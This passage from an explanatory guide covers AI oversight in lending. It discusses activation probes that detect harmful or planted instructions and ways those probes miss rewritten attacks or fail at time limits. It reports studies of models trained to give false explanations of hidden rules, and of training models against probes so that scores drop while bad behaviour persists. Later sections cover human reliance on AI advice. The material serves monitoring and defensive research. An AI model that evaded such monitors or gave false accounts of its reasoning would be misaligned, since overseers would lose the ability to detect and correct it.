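Long prompts were the hardest case for existing probe designs. Suppose a harmful request takes up 50 tokens that score +4 each, inside 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that score −1 each. The average is almost −1, so a probe that averages over tokens will miss the request. A probe that uses the highest single score will catch it, but any one of the 900,000 tokens in a harmless prompt of that length could then cause a false alarm. One probe that used the highest score raised false alarms on 44% of long, harmless prompts.

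The design the researchers selected computes a weighted average for each run of ten consecutive tokens, using learned weights, and takes the highest result. It also identifies the run that caused the alert, so a lender using this design could show its reviewer the passage.

The researchers compared their probes with Gemini models that read the text of each request and classified it:

| Classifier | False alarms: ordinary short requests | False alarms: harmless security questions | Missed attacks: long prompts | Missed attacks: spread over several turns | Missed attacks: rewritten to avoid detection | Weighted error |
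|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 1.1% | 11.4% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The selected probe was clearly better than the simple one and roughly comparable with the larger text classifiers. In places, the paper says a variant of the probe outperformed all the language models, but that variant's weighted error was 2.50%, higher than Flash's. The error bars are wide, so neither ranking is reliable.

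The probe's main advantage is that it needs less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a text classifier, because the model has already computed the activations. The researchers also combined the probe with a text classifier, Flash. They used the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sent the rest, about 8% of cases, to Flash. The combination had a lower error than either one alone.

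When a probe looks for a rare property, its flags need a second check. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a million requests contain 100 attacks. At its error rates for short requests, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so nobody should lose an account because of a flag alone.

Training on long prompts also helped, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. No design was best on every kind of request. The selected probe's misses on rewritten attacks show that it is far from stopping a determined attacker. The study covers only what users send to the model, so it doesn't show how well such probes would judge the model's answers. Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini.

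### Stopping the answer or only recording it

The lender also has to decide whether its probe should be able to stop the assistant. Undercurrent, the open-source software that Khatri describes, runs probes on live models and offers both options.

An inline probe runs as part of generation and can end the request. An asynchronous probe receives copies of the activations through a queue while the model keeps generating. It adds no delay but can only report what it finds.

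In a demonstration, an inline toxicity probe scored a polite comment about a recipe at 0.025 and let GPT-2 reply. It scored an insult at 0.991, and generation stopped after one token. Stopping can be slower in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models to many users at once. The request continues for at least one more token, and waiting for one user's probe delays every request in the same batch.

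An inline probe can also be slow or crash. By default, Undercurrent waits for as long as the probe takes. The operator can set a time limit instead, and then has to choose what happens when it runs out:

| Setting | What happens at the time limit | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | The model continues without the check | Monitoring quality |
| Fail closed | The request ends | Safety checks, where an unchecked answer is worse than none |

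After five failures in a row, the software stops applying the time limit, logs a warning and returns to its default mode. Based on Khatri's description of that mode, generation would then wait for the slow probe, and the fail-open or fail-closed setting would no longer apply. An operator should test this case before relying on the probe for safety.

Asynchronous probes have a different weakness because their queue can fill up. Khatri tested a deliberately slow probe that took a tenth of a second per activation record. When the software could discard records, the model kept its normal speed but the probe missed about half of them. When the software had to keep every record, generation ran at less than half its normal speed. An auditor reading the log should therefore ask how many records the software discarded.

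These tests used a small model on a laptop. Eight moderately complex inline probes added about 1.3 milliseconds to each token, or 2.7%, which was within the normal variation between runs. Khatri makes no claim about the slowdown on the faster chips that large services use, where the same delay would be a bigger share of each step.

To catch planted instructions, the lender should probably use an inline probe at the end of the prompt, since the instruction is already in the file before the assistant writes anything. The probe can fail closed, meaning that the system withholds the draft if the probe fails, because the officer can still read the file. An asynchronous probe would be enough for a monthly count of drafts that flatter the officer. Khatri warns that a probe should never be the only safety control. Because the scores are derived from people's files, Khatri also recommends telling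 users what the operator monitors and keeping the results no longer than necessary.

### The same probe on different servers

An auditor who reruns a saved file may get a different score from the one in the log, even with the same model and probe. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order can depend on how many requests the server handles together, and the size of the rounding depends on the number format.

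In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to recognise either positive film reviews or spam messages. Khatri then ran each probe with other batch sizes and number formats to test whether these changes mattered.

When the probes read the prompt, only 0.076% of their verdicts changed, or about one in 1,300. When they read the twentieth token of the model's answer, 2.8% changed. Nearly all of that came from cases where the two runs had produced different text:

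| What the probe read | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.08% |
| Token 20, where the tokens checked in both runs matched | 0.15% |
| Token 20, where they differed | 12.9% |

A rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer then depends on that word. The probes were mostly stable, but they were applied to different answers.

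Overall accuracy hid most of the changed verdicts. At token 20, 2.8% of the verdicts had changed, but accuracy moved by only about 0.3 percentage points because the changes that raised it nearly cancelled those that lowered it. The same person's file could still get an alert on one server and not on another, so a lender should compare verdicts file by file. The lender should also save the assistant's exact text and the server settings with each score, so that an auditor can run the probe on the original text instead of generating a new answer.

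With a more precise 32-bit format, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts. But film reviews and spam are easy to classify, and Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive to such changes because more of their cases are near the threshold.

### When the model's own explanation is missing or false

Probes test for a property that someone has already named. An auditor may instead want to discover an unknown rule, for example that an assistant refuses Harbour applicants while blaming late payments. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether looking inside a model helps auditors find such rules.

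Researchers trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes/no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. A third of the copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to give a false one based on unrelated facts.

Another language model then played the auditor. It saw ten of a copy's decisions, sometimes with one extra source of information, and wrote down what it thought the rule was. A further model used that rule to predict the copy's other 90 decisions. These are the percentages it got right:

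| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Gradients measure how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would shift if its internal representation of each fact changed slightly, and relevance patching refines this idea. These two methods helped when the explanation was missing or false. The other methods, which mostly describe what a model represents or try to trace its computation, added no reliable benefit. When the explanation was true, asking the model worked best.

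The gains look small partly because the auditor had to work out exact cut-offs as well as the relevant facts. For models with no explanation, relevance patching raised a separate score, for naming the right facts, from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100.

Zhong and colleagues also examined why the other methods failed. Whether a fact was part of the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but at most 2.3% for the methods based on autoencoders or on internal word predictions. For some of those methods, the score depended mostly on which fact was being scored. They could detect that the model had read the car's colour, but not whether the colour mattered.

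The test was artificial and may have put some tools at a disadvantage. The autoencoders, for instance, were built for the original model, before anyone trained a rule into it. The auditor also couldn't choose its own test cases. A real auditor who suspects a rule about Harbour can change the address and rerun the file, which may be easier and more convincing than any of these methods. Internal methods are more useful for deciding which facts to change first.

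### Training a model against its own probe

If a probe can detect dishonesty, developers could train a model to lower the probe's score. This is tempting because ordinary training rewards answers that look honest, and a probe might flag a false answer that a human rater would accept.

The objection is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Training could lower the score without improving the behaviour, as happened with Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning, leaving reviewers without a warning. Thezvi calls training on such signals "the most forbidden technique", but others, including the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, argue that its benefits and risks are worth studying experimentally.

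Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, ran an early test on a model with 1 billion parameters. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. A probe picked the least and most toxic reply, and the researchers trained the model to prefer the former. For comparison, they trained another copy with a classifier that read the text. They then fitted new probes to see whether toxicity was still detectable:

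| Judge used in training | Toxic replies afterwards | AUC of newly fitted probes |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.926 |
| Average of ten probes | 15% | 0.992 |

The untrained model gave toxic replies 23% of the time. As with the loan models, a higher AUC means better ranking, in this case of toxic replies above harmless ones. Training with a probe reduced toxicity slightly less than training with the text classifier but, contrary to the objection, left toxicity easier to detect.

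Wehner and Fritz also tried adding the probe's score directly to the training penalty while the model learned from toxic comments. This barely helped, although newly fitted probes still worked well. Toxic replies rose to 35%, compared with 38% without the probe.

Both results are tentative. The researchers ran each experiment once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the gap between 11% and 14% is three replies. They also can't tell whether the model stopped producing toxic content internally or only stopped writing it.

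*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested larger models and found that it matters whether the probe stays fixed. At each step, the model wrote answers, a probe scored its activations, and training pushed the score down while limiting other changes to the model. The researchers kept the probe fixed in one version and repeatedly refitted it to the model's current activations in the other.

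With fixed probes, the score reached its target but the models still gave a lot of harmful help, as the objection predicts. Harmful help fell substantially when the probes were continually updated. In a separate experiment on honesty, a 14-billion-parameter model's score on a test of lying under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probe design, with no loss of general ability.

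The researchers then fitted new probes to the trained models. These probes had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the values before training.

The models didn't always behave as a developer would want, because a probe penalises bad answers without specifying a good one. The models trained against harmfulness almost never refused openly. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish", and many other answers were broken text. The model trained for honesty didn't have this problem, and its answers stayed coherent.

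These experiments are good evidence that training on a probe doesn't always destroy the signal, but weaker evidence that the signal is safe to rely on afterwards. The new probes were trained on labelled conversations and tested on others of the same kind. The results therefore show that the model's activations still separate harmful text from harmless text, but not that a probe would catch the bad answers the trained model still gives in unfamiliar situations. Refitting a probe also requires trustworthy labels, which are easy to get for toxic comments but much harder for lies that nobody has noticed.

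A developer who trains against a probe should therefore judge the result by the model's behaviour, not by that probe's score. The developer should also fit new probes after training and test them on different data. A lender that buys its assistant can at least ask the supplier whether it trained against the signals the lender plans to monitor.

### Who can use the signal

Internal signals are mainly useful to engineers, auditors and safety reviewers, who can look at the raw text, rerun the model and measure how often a probe is wrong. A loan officer can use an alert if it points to something they can check, but the applicant can do very little with one.

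A high probe score shows that information is present in the model, but not that the model used it to reach an answer. Suppose the lender trains a probe to detect whether an applicant lives in Harbour. The probe will probably be almost perfect because the assistant has just read the address, but it would score just as high if the address had no effect on the recommendation. Barez and colleagues consider probes suitable for finding encoded information, including sensitive information, and for deciding what to investigate first. They advise against using a probe alone to claim that a model relied on something. A low score is also inconclusive, since the information may be present in a form the probe can't read.

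This matters less when the aim is only to raise an alarm. Barez and colleagues describe probes that identified when a model was about to show a deliberately planted hidden behaviour, with an AUC above 0.99. The probes were useful even though they didn't explain how the behaviour worked.

Engineers can test whether a model uses the information by removing the part of the activations that the probe reads:

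new activations = h − [(h · w)/(w · w)] × w

Here h is the list of activations and w is the probe's list of weights. If h is (2, 1) and w is (3, 4), then h · w is 10 and w · w is 25, so the engineer subtracts 0.4 × (3, 4) and gets (0.8, −0.6). The probe's weighted sum is now 0. If the recommendation changes when the model continues from the new activations, the district probably affected it, although the edit may have disturbed something else. If it doesn't change, the model may have stored the district elsewhere too.

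For a refused applicant, rerunning the file with a Hill address is simpler, and the lender can explain the result in a sentence.

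## Choosing when a person sees the explanation

A one-sentence explanation could reach the loan officer before they open the file, beside the 18%, or after they have decided for themselves. The timing might change their decision even if the wording stays the same. People's later judgements tend to shift towards information they saw early, an effect called anchoring. An officer who starts with "18%, refuse" may read three months without wages as a warning, while one who starts with the bank statements may notice that the applicant does seasonal work.

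The lender wants appropriate reliance, meaning that officers accept the system's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Advice here means the estimate or recommendation without its reasons. Most experiments on timing have varied when people see the advice, and most experiments on explanations have not varied timing, so applying their results to the timing of explanations requires care.

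### Five moments in one decision

| Moment | What the officer might see | Reason to show it then | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before examining the case | How the formula works and where it is weak | The officer has time to read it, and it doesn't favour either decision | The officer forgets it by the time it matters |
| Together with the advice | 18%, with the contributions of risk score, income and district | The officer can check each reason while reading the file | Anchoring |
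| After a provisional decision | The same screen, once the officer has entered their own answer | The officer has read the file independently | The officer defends the first answer and ignores good advice |
| On request | A button that opens the reasons | It saves time and space | The officer doesn't ask when it would help most |
| After the final decision | The reasons, and later whether the borrower repaid | The officer can learn from it, and a reviewer can check the decision | It comes too late for this applicant |

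The first row works only for explanations of the model as a whole. Contributions for one applicant reveal the advice, because an officer who sees −0.50, −0.40 and −0.29 can guess that the formula's advice is refusal. A warning such as "we have repayment records for only 20 people in a similar position" doesn't suggest either decision, so it can come first.

If a person makes a provisional decision before seeing the explanation, the file gets two independent readings, which should catch more mistakes than one reading that the person then repeats. But people are reluctant to reverse a decision they have just made, and they tend to look for evidence that supports it.

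Explanations on request suit an officer with a long queue, but people probably ask for reasons most often when the advice surprises them. If the officer and the formula have made the same mistake, the advice won't surprise the officer, so nothing will prompt the officer to look at the explanation.

An explanation shown after the final decision can still help an auditor, and this is also when the applicant receives the legal notice. Loan officers will learn from such explanations only slowly, since the lender may wait a year or more to find out whether a borrower repays.

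### Nineteen radiologists and 40 X-rays

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the timing of AI advice with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked the same 40 dog X-rays for 33 findings. For each finding, the AI gave a confidence level but no explanation, and it put a red flag on findings at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output with the X-ray. The other eight saw it after entering provisional answers, which they could then revise.

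To score the answers, the researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 experts who had labelled the image earlier had marked it.

| | Saw the advice at once | Decided first |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Unflagged findings marked as present | 7% | 8% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the clearest findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
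| Accuracy on the clearest findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The "clearest" findings are those the researchers expected experts to agree on most. Across all findings, the AI alone was right 94% of the time, so both groups did slightly worse than the AI advising them.

The best evidence of anchoring comes from findings close to the 60% threshold. Findings the AI rated at 55–59% should look almost as suspicious on an X-ray as those it rated at 60–65%, but only the higher-rated ones had a flag. Radiologists who saw the advice at once marked 20% of findings just below the threshold as present, compared with 48% of those just above it. Among radiologists who decided first, the share rose from 25% to 40%. This second group had settled most of its answers before seeing any flags, so the images probably account for much of its 15-point rise. The first group's rise was 13 points larger,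 and the flags are the likely cause of that difference.

Anchoring was weak for findings that needed immediate care. When the AI flagged one of these, the first group marked it as present in 67% of their answers and the second group in 65%. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%.

The radiologists who decided first barely used the advice. They changed 70 of their 10,560 judgements, which was about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's flags. They found the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they had marked a critical finding that the AI hadn't flagged (9% of the time, compared with 22%). Deciding first may have protected them from bad advice mainly by leading them to disregard advice in general. Both groups took about the same time, averaging about 190 seconds per image, although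 individuals varied a lot.

In the last two rows of the table, seeing the advice at once raises accuracy by 2 percentage points when the AI is right and lowers it by 4 when the AI is wrong. Taken at face value, these figures mean that both orders give equal accuracy if the AI is right two-thirds of the time, since 2 × 2/3 = 4 × 1/3. Seeing the advice at once gives more correct answers if the AI is right more often than that, and fewer if it is right less often. Choosing the order this way assumes that every error is equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine or lending.

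The figures are too uncertain to use as a formula. The 62% and 66% have standard errors of 2 and 4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and they come from a breakdown that the researchers devised after seeing their main results. The gap between 71% and 65% has a p-value of 0.07, which counts as significant only because the researchers had set their threshold at 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05. The radiologists also worked without the animals' histories and knew that their answers wouldn't affect any treatment.

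For a designer of explanations, the study's main limitation is that it varied only when people saw the advice, not whether the advice came with an explanation. An explanation beside each flag might have strengthened the anchoring by making the flag more convincing, or weakened it by giving the radiologist something to check.

### Making people commit first

Asking people for a provisional decision is one form of cognitive forcing, which discourages them from accepting advice quickly and pushes them to think for themselves. Other forms make people request the advice or wait for it to load.

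In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared three cognitive forcing designs, one of which asked people to decide first, with the simpler approach of showing an explanation alongside the advice. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the forcing designs reduced overreliance more, but participants liked them less. This is better evidence than the radiology study that forcing can limit the damage from bad advice. But the participants were lay people, and Fogliato and colleagues report that in two other experiments with lay people, asking for a first prediction brought only marginal gains in one and made no detectable difference in the other.

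Giving a provisional answer first doesn't always protect people from the AI's mistakes, either. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about planning meals for someone with diabetes. They answered each question alone, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. When the AI was wrong, participants abandoned 94 of their 203 initially correct answers (46%), which is close to the rate at which they corrected their wrong answers when the AI was right (200 of 481, or 42%).

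Participants then saw one of six aids, such as a text explanation or the AI's confidence level. The paper's summary says text explanations improved accuracy, but its results section says visual ones did, so neither result is safe to rely on.

The radiologists, who had a median of nine years' experience, almost never changed their answers, while lay people gave up nearly half of their correct ones. Expertise is a plausible reason for the difference, but the tasks differed too. A radiologist who wanted to revise had to go back through 33 findings, while someone planning a meal had one answer to reconsider. A lender should therefore expect new and experienced loan officers to react differently to the same screen.

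Spillner and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Everyone made a first prediction before seeing an AI's advice, so the study can't show whether deciding first helped, but it does show what people do with an explanation once they have an opinion. Each participant judged 15 students, and the AI was right about 11 of them. Participants' first answers were right 65.5% of the time and their final answers 72.3%, almost the same as the AI's 73%.

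When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer in 48% of the cases where it was right and 34% of those where it was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they rejected about half of the corrections they needed. The longer they had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to change it.

Participants also spent about half as long on the second decision when the AI agreed with them. In one round, the researchers hid an instruction in an explanation to test whether people were reading, and 87% missed it. All of those participants had already chosen the answer that the AI recommended. The researchers concluded that people probably skip explanations that confirm what they think. This is a reason not to rely on an explanation to reveal a mistake that the officer and the formula share.

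### The same advice with and without reasons

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to keep the advice the same and vary only the explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) did this with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. They all got advice from an AI that was right about 75% of the cars, and half also saw a short written explanation.

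| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the advice when it was right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected the advice when it was wrong | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Only the first difference was statistically reliable. Explanations raised overall accuracy by about 3 points because they made people more willing to accept advice that was usually right. They didn't help people spot wrong advice. Even the best group was right only 66.9% of the time, so participants would have done better by accepting all the advice.

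Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. This made them accept more advice, whether right or wrong, and they rejected wrong advice 35.8% of the time, compared with 41.9% without the extra information. The effect appeared when the two assessments agreed. People took this agreement as proof that the advice was right, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the final advice was no more accurate in those cases. A lender that displays "bureau: high risk" next to "formula: refuse" invites the same mistake, and there is even less reason to trust the agreement there because the formula already uses the bureau's score.

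Explanations can also change where people look. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) asked 16 hospital staff, mostly ward managers, to accept or decline six suggested changes to a shift plan. Each person did this once with the suggestions alone and once with a brief reason under each suggestion, such as "reduction of overstaffing". They wore glasses that tracked their eye movements.

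With explanations, people spent a median of 63.5% of their viewing time on the shift plan, compared with 71.2% without them, and 23.7% on the advice, compared with 18.8%. Their total viewing time was almost the same, about 162 seconds on average. They accepted 4.50 of the six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, and their confidence hardly changed either.

The researchers suggest that people used the explanation as reassurance instead of checking the plan. The eye tracking fits that, but the researchers didn't measure whether the accepted suggestions were good, so the loss of attention may have done no harm. With 16 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate change in acceptance. In interviews, 11 people called the explanations meaningful and useful, which shows that favourable comments reveal little about behaviour.

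The loan officer's equivalent of the shift plan is the applicant's file. If the reason shown is "low income", the officer may accept it without opening the payslip. Showing "income: $35,000, from the payslip dated 3 May" with a link to the document would at least point them to the evidence.

The format of an explanation may also matter. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, participants saw the important facts highlighted, a bar chart, a paragraph of text, or no explanation. Text and bar charts persuaded more people to switch than highlighting or no explanation did. Among people with no experience of AI, text was about equally persuasive when the AI was right (76.7% switched) and when it was wrong (73.3%). However, the researchers tested text and bar charts in a second round with a different AI, so the format may not fully explain why more people switched.

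### Explaining an action before it happens

*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) varied the timing of explanations, but in a setting where people had little to decide. In the study, 32 people rode in a simulated self-driving car. In one drive, the car announced its reason 7 seconds before an unexpected manoeuvre, for example "Emergency vehicle approaching. Stopping." In another, it gave the reason within a second after the manoeuvre. In a third, it gave no explanations, and in a fourth, it asked for permission to act.

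Participants gave the car the highest trust ratings when it explained before acting. Explaining afterwards didn't raise trust ratings above those for no explanation. The researchers reason that people trust a machine more when they can predict what it will do. Someone who hears about the emergency vehicle first expects the car to stop, so they don't have to wonder what went wrong. Asking for permission didn't raise the trust ratings, and participants thought the car was less intelligent when it asked than when it explained and then acted.

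These results don't show that early explanations improve decisions. Participants followed the instruction not to take over the driving, and the car's manoeuvres were always reasonable, so a participant who trusted it completely could not have made a mistake. A test of decisions would need some bad manoeuvres and a brake pedal, and in that test an early announcement might lead people to sit through an error. Anxiety and mental effort didn't differ reliably between the drives. Each drive also had its own set of events, which may account for part of the difference in trust.

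A lender could easily repeat this mistake by asking officers whether they trust the formula more when the reasons appear early. The officers might well say yes while approving and refusing the same applicants as before, or while accepting more of the formula's errors.

### When time is short

Time pressure seems to make people rely more on advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a 10-second countdown.

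| | Average error alone | Average error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 13.6 points | 11.7 points |
| Countdown | 15.3 points | 12.2 points |

The researchers then estimated how much weight the experts gave to the AI. When the AI's estimate was 10 points higher, the expert's final answer was about 4 points higher without a countdown and about 5 points higher with one, after adjusting for the expert's own earlier estimate. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

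A smaller average error didn't mean better decisions at a cut-off. One kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers also checked which side of 25% each answer fell on. In 67 of the 560 answers given with the AI, the expert had moved to the AI's side of the cut-off. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38 (about 7% of the 560). The countdown didn't make these harmful changes more frequent, but the answers involved were further from the truth with it (27.8 points off, against 19.4 without it). A lender with a 50% cut-off could likewise get estimates that are closer on average but decisions that are no better.

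No group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 changes may be ordinary variation between two estimates made weeks apart. The screen showed the AI's estimate together with example images and marks on the detected cells. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the AI's estimate from the effect of these explanations.

Doctors have more than one way to use imperfect advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested 228 US critical care physicians on difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to choose a combination of fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A panel of five experts had already rated every option. The researchers gave each physician one of three kinds of advice and left one case without any, for comparison:

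| Advice | Chose an optimal treatment | Would have done so by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did best, even though the recommendations were mostly poor. The researchers had expected the less direct forms of advice to protect physicians' own reasoning. Physicians given a single recommendation often chose a treatment one step away from the AI's suggestion, such as the same amount of fluid with a different vasopressor plan. Some wrote that the recommendation made them think harder about the patient. Physicians who saw several options complained that the suggestions conflicted.

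The single recommendation was reliably better than the list of options to avoid, but its lead over no advice could be due to chance. The study varied the form of the advice, not its timing, and didn't test explanations. Physicians also took a median of 106 seconds per written case, which is quick but much calmer than an emergency. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that advice shown immediately always replaces a person's own thinking.

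Shorter explanations can save time, though there is less evidence that they improve decisions. *Less or More* (Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues, 2025) asked 44 people to respond to a language model's everyday suggestions, such as which app to open next, on a simulated smartwatch. Participants tried the suggestions with no explanation, with an explanation in full sentences, and with a compact one that listed the activity, object, location and goal the model had inferred. The compact version reduced mental effort and the time people took to act. When it was always visible, people also accepted more suggestions. But they found it less satisfying than full sentences because it left out detail.

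A fourth, adaptive version showed the compact explanation automatically when the model had low confidence, and on request otherwise. It did less for trust and satisfaction than keeping the explanation visible. Participants liked the control, but asking took extra effort. As with the car, trust and acceptance are poor measures of whether people chose well. An adaptive display also needs the model's confidence to be accurate, because when the model is confidently wrong, the explanation stays hidden unless the person asks for it.

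Adding a measure of uncertainty isn't a simple remedy. In another part of the scheduling study, Rollwagen and colleagues added a shaded band to a forecast of how much care patients would need, with a wider band meaning a less certain forecast. Even with a note explaining how to read the band, many participants picked the day with the highest peak instead of the day with the widest band. Their confidence in their decisions fell from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. A doctor in a hurry would probably do better with a sentence such as "This forecast is unreliable for Tuesday."

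### A rule for the loan officer

A lender whose officers have a few minutes per file could use this order:

1. During training, officers learn how the formula works and which applicants it handles badly.
2. The file opens with the original entries, their sources and any warning about thin data, but no estimate.
3. The officer enters "approve", "refuse" or "ask for more evidence", with the main reason.
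4. The screen shows the estimate, the cut-off and the contributions, each beside the fact it came from.
5. If the officer and the formula disagree, the officer names the fact that accounts for the difference before making a final decision.

Suppose the officer provisionally approves this applicant because a better-paid job starts next month. The screen then shows 18%, with the risk score as the largest reason. The new job may justify overruling the formula, but the officer now has a reason to look closely at the bureau's report, which they hadn't done before. If they had seen the 18% first, they might have stopped reading before reaching the job offer.

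There is fairly good evidence from both the radiology study and the cognitive forcing experiment that the third step reduces the influence of the advice. The evidence that it leads to better loan decisions is weak. These studies did not test loan officers, and the radiologists who decided first were no more accurate overall. The main danger is that experienced officers will ignore good advice.

The fifth step is meant to reduce that danger. Fogliato and colleagues suggest a similar step, but they didn't test it. They propose a written reason or a second opinion when a radiologist disagrees with confident advice on a critical finding. The fifth step won't help when the officer and the formula give the same wrong answer. To catch those mistakes, the lender needs a colleague to review a sample of the cases where the two agreed, without seeing either answer.

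The lender should include the contributions in the fourth step because they show the officer which entries to check, and should keep the original documents one click away. The used-car study gives moderate support for the claim that reasons make people accept good advice more often, but none for the claim that reasons help them catch bad advice.

The order would be wrong for a lender that has tested its formula and found it far more accurate than its officers, if mistakes in either direction cost about the same. That lender might do better to show officers the estimate at once and have them look only for facts the formula doesn't include.

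### A rule for an urgent clinical decision

A doctor treating a patient whose blood pressure is falling can't stop to fill in a form before seeing the advice. The system should immediately show one recommendation and one reason that the doctor can check at the bedside, such as "Start a vasopressor: pressure still low after 2 litres of fluid." Further detail can appear when the doctor presses a button. Doctors' training should cover how the model works and when it fails, and the review afterwards should give a full account of the case.

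The sepsis experiment, which was large and randomised but used written cases, moderately supports the preference for a single recommendation. Support for adding a brief reason is weaker. The smartwatch study suggests that a compact explanation takes less effort to read, but choosing an app is very different from choosing a drug. No study here compared explanations shown before, during and after an urgent decision and measured whether the decision was right, so the timing in this rule is based mostly on the lack of time for anything else.

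Showing advice at once is safe only if the advice is good for the patients who need it. The pathology study suggests that experts give advice more weight when they are hurried, and its experts made larger errors when advice misled them under time pressure. Sivaraman and colleagues also compared their AI's recommendations with the treatments that 6,928 real patients had received. The recommendations looked better overall, but not for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems. A hospital should therefore check accuracy on difficult cases separately, and have the system show a plain warning instead of a recommendation in the kinds of cases where it does badly.

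Some doctors will have formed a view before they reach the screen. They could first say it aloud to a colleague, which takes a few seconds and gives the team something to compare with the system's advice. This is a form of cognitive forcing, though none of these studies tested whether it works in an emergency.

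## Delivering explanations in service and testing their placement

The loan officer's routine works only if the contributions are ready when the officer enters a provisional decision. The loan formula produces them instantly. Calculating them for a tree ensemble or a neural network can take long enough that the lender has to decide when to do it.

### With every output, in batches or on request

In the experiments in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explaining a credit model's outputs for 9,000 people took about 24 hours on one data-centre chip, or 9.6 seconds per person. At that rate, a lender with 1,000 applications a day needs 2.7 hours of computing to explain them all, but 32 minutes if officers ask for reasons in one case out of five.

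| When to compute | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| With every output | The lender pays for explanations nobody reads | A slow or crashed calculation holds up the file |
| In batches, such as overnight | The same computing, but at quiet times | The record changes after the batch has run |
| On request | The lender pays only for what people open | People give up waiting, and most files have no explanation for an auditor to read |

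Suppose the bureau corrects this applicant's risk score from 2 to 1 in the afternoon. The officer could then see the new estimate of 27% beside last night's chart, which still gives the risk score a contribution of −0.50 when it should now be 0. The software should discard a batch explanation whenever an input changes.

A lender can mix these options. Every refusal needs reasons, so it makes sense to compute explanations for refusals automatically and explanations for approvals only on request. If officers make a provisional decision before seeing the estimate, the software can compute the explanation while they read the file, and they won't notice the 9.6 seconds it takes.

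Ramachandram and colleagues recommend a fallback for when an explanation can't be calculated, such as a simpler explanation, a saved one from a similar case, or none. Reusing a saved explanation would be a mistake in lending, because the reasons would be another applicant's. The lender should show the officer the original record with the message "Reasons unavailable" and hold the applicant's letter until the calculation works, as long as the letter still meets the 30-day limit.

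### Storing an explanation or recreating it later

The lender can store the explanation exactly as people saw it, along with the other records an auditor will need. This takes almost no space, since a chart of contributions is only a few numbers, but it gives the lender more personal data to protect. A stored chart isn't enough to answer a new question, such as whether a higher income would have changed the decision.

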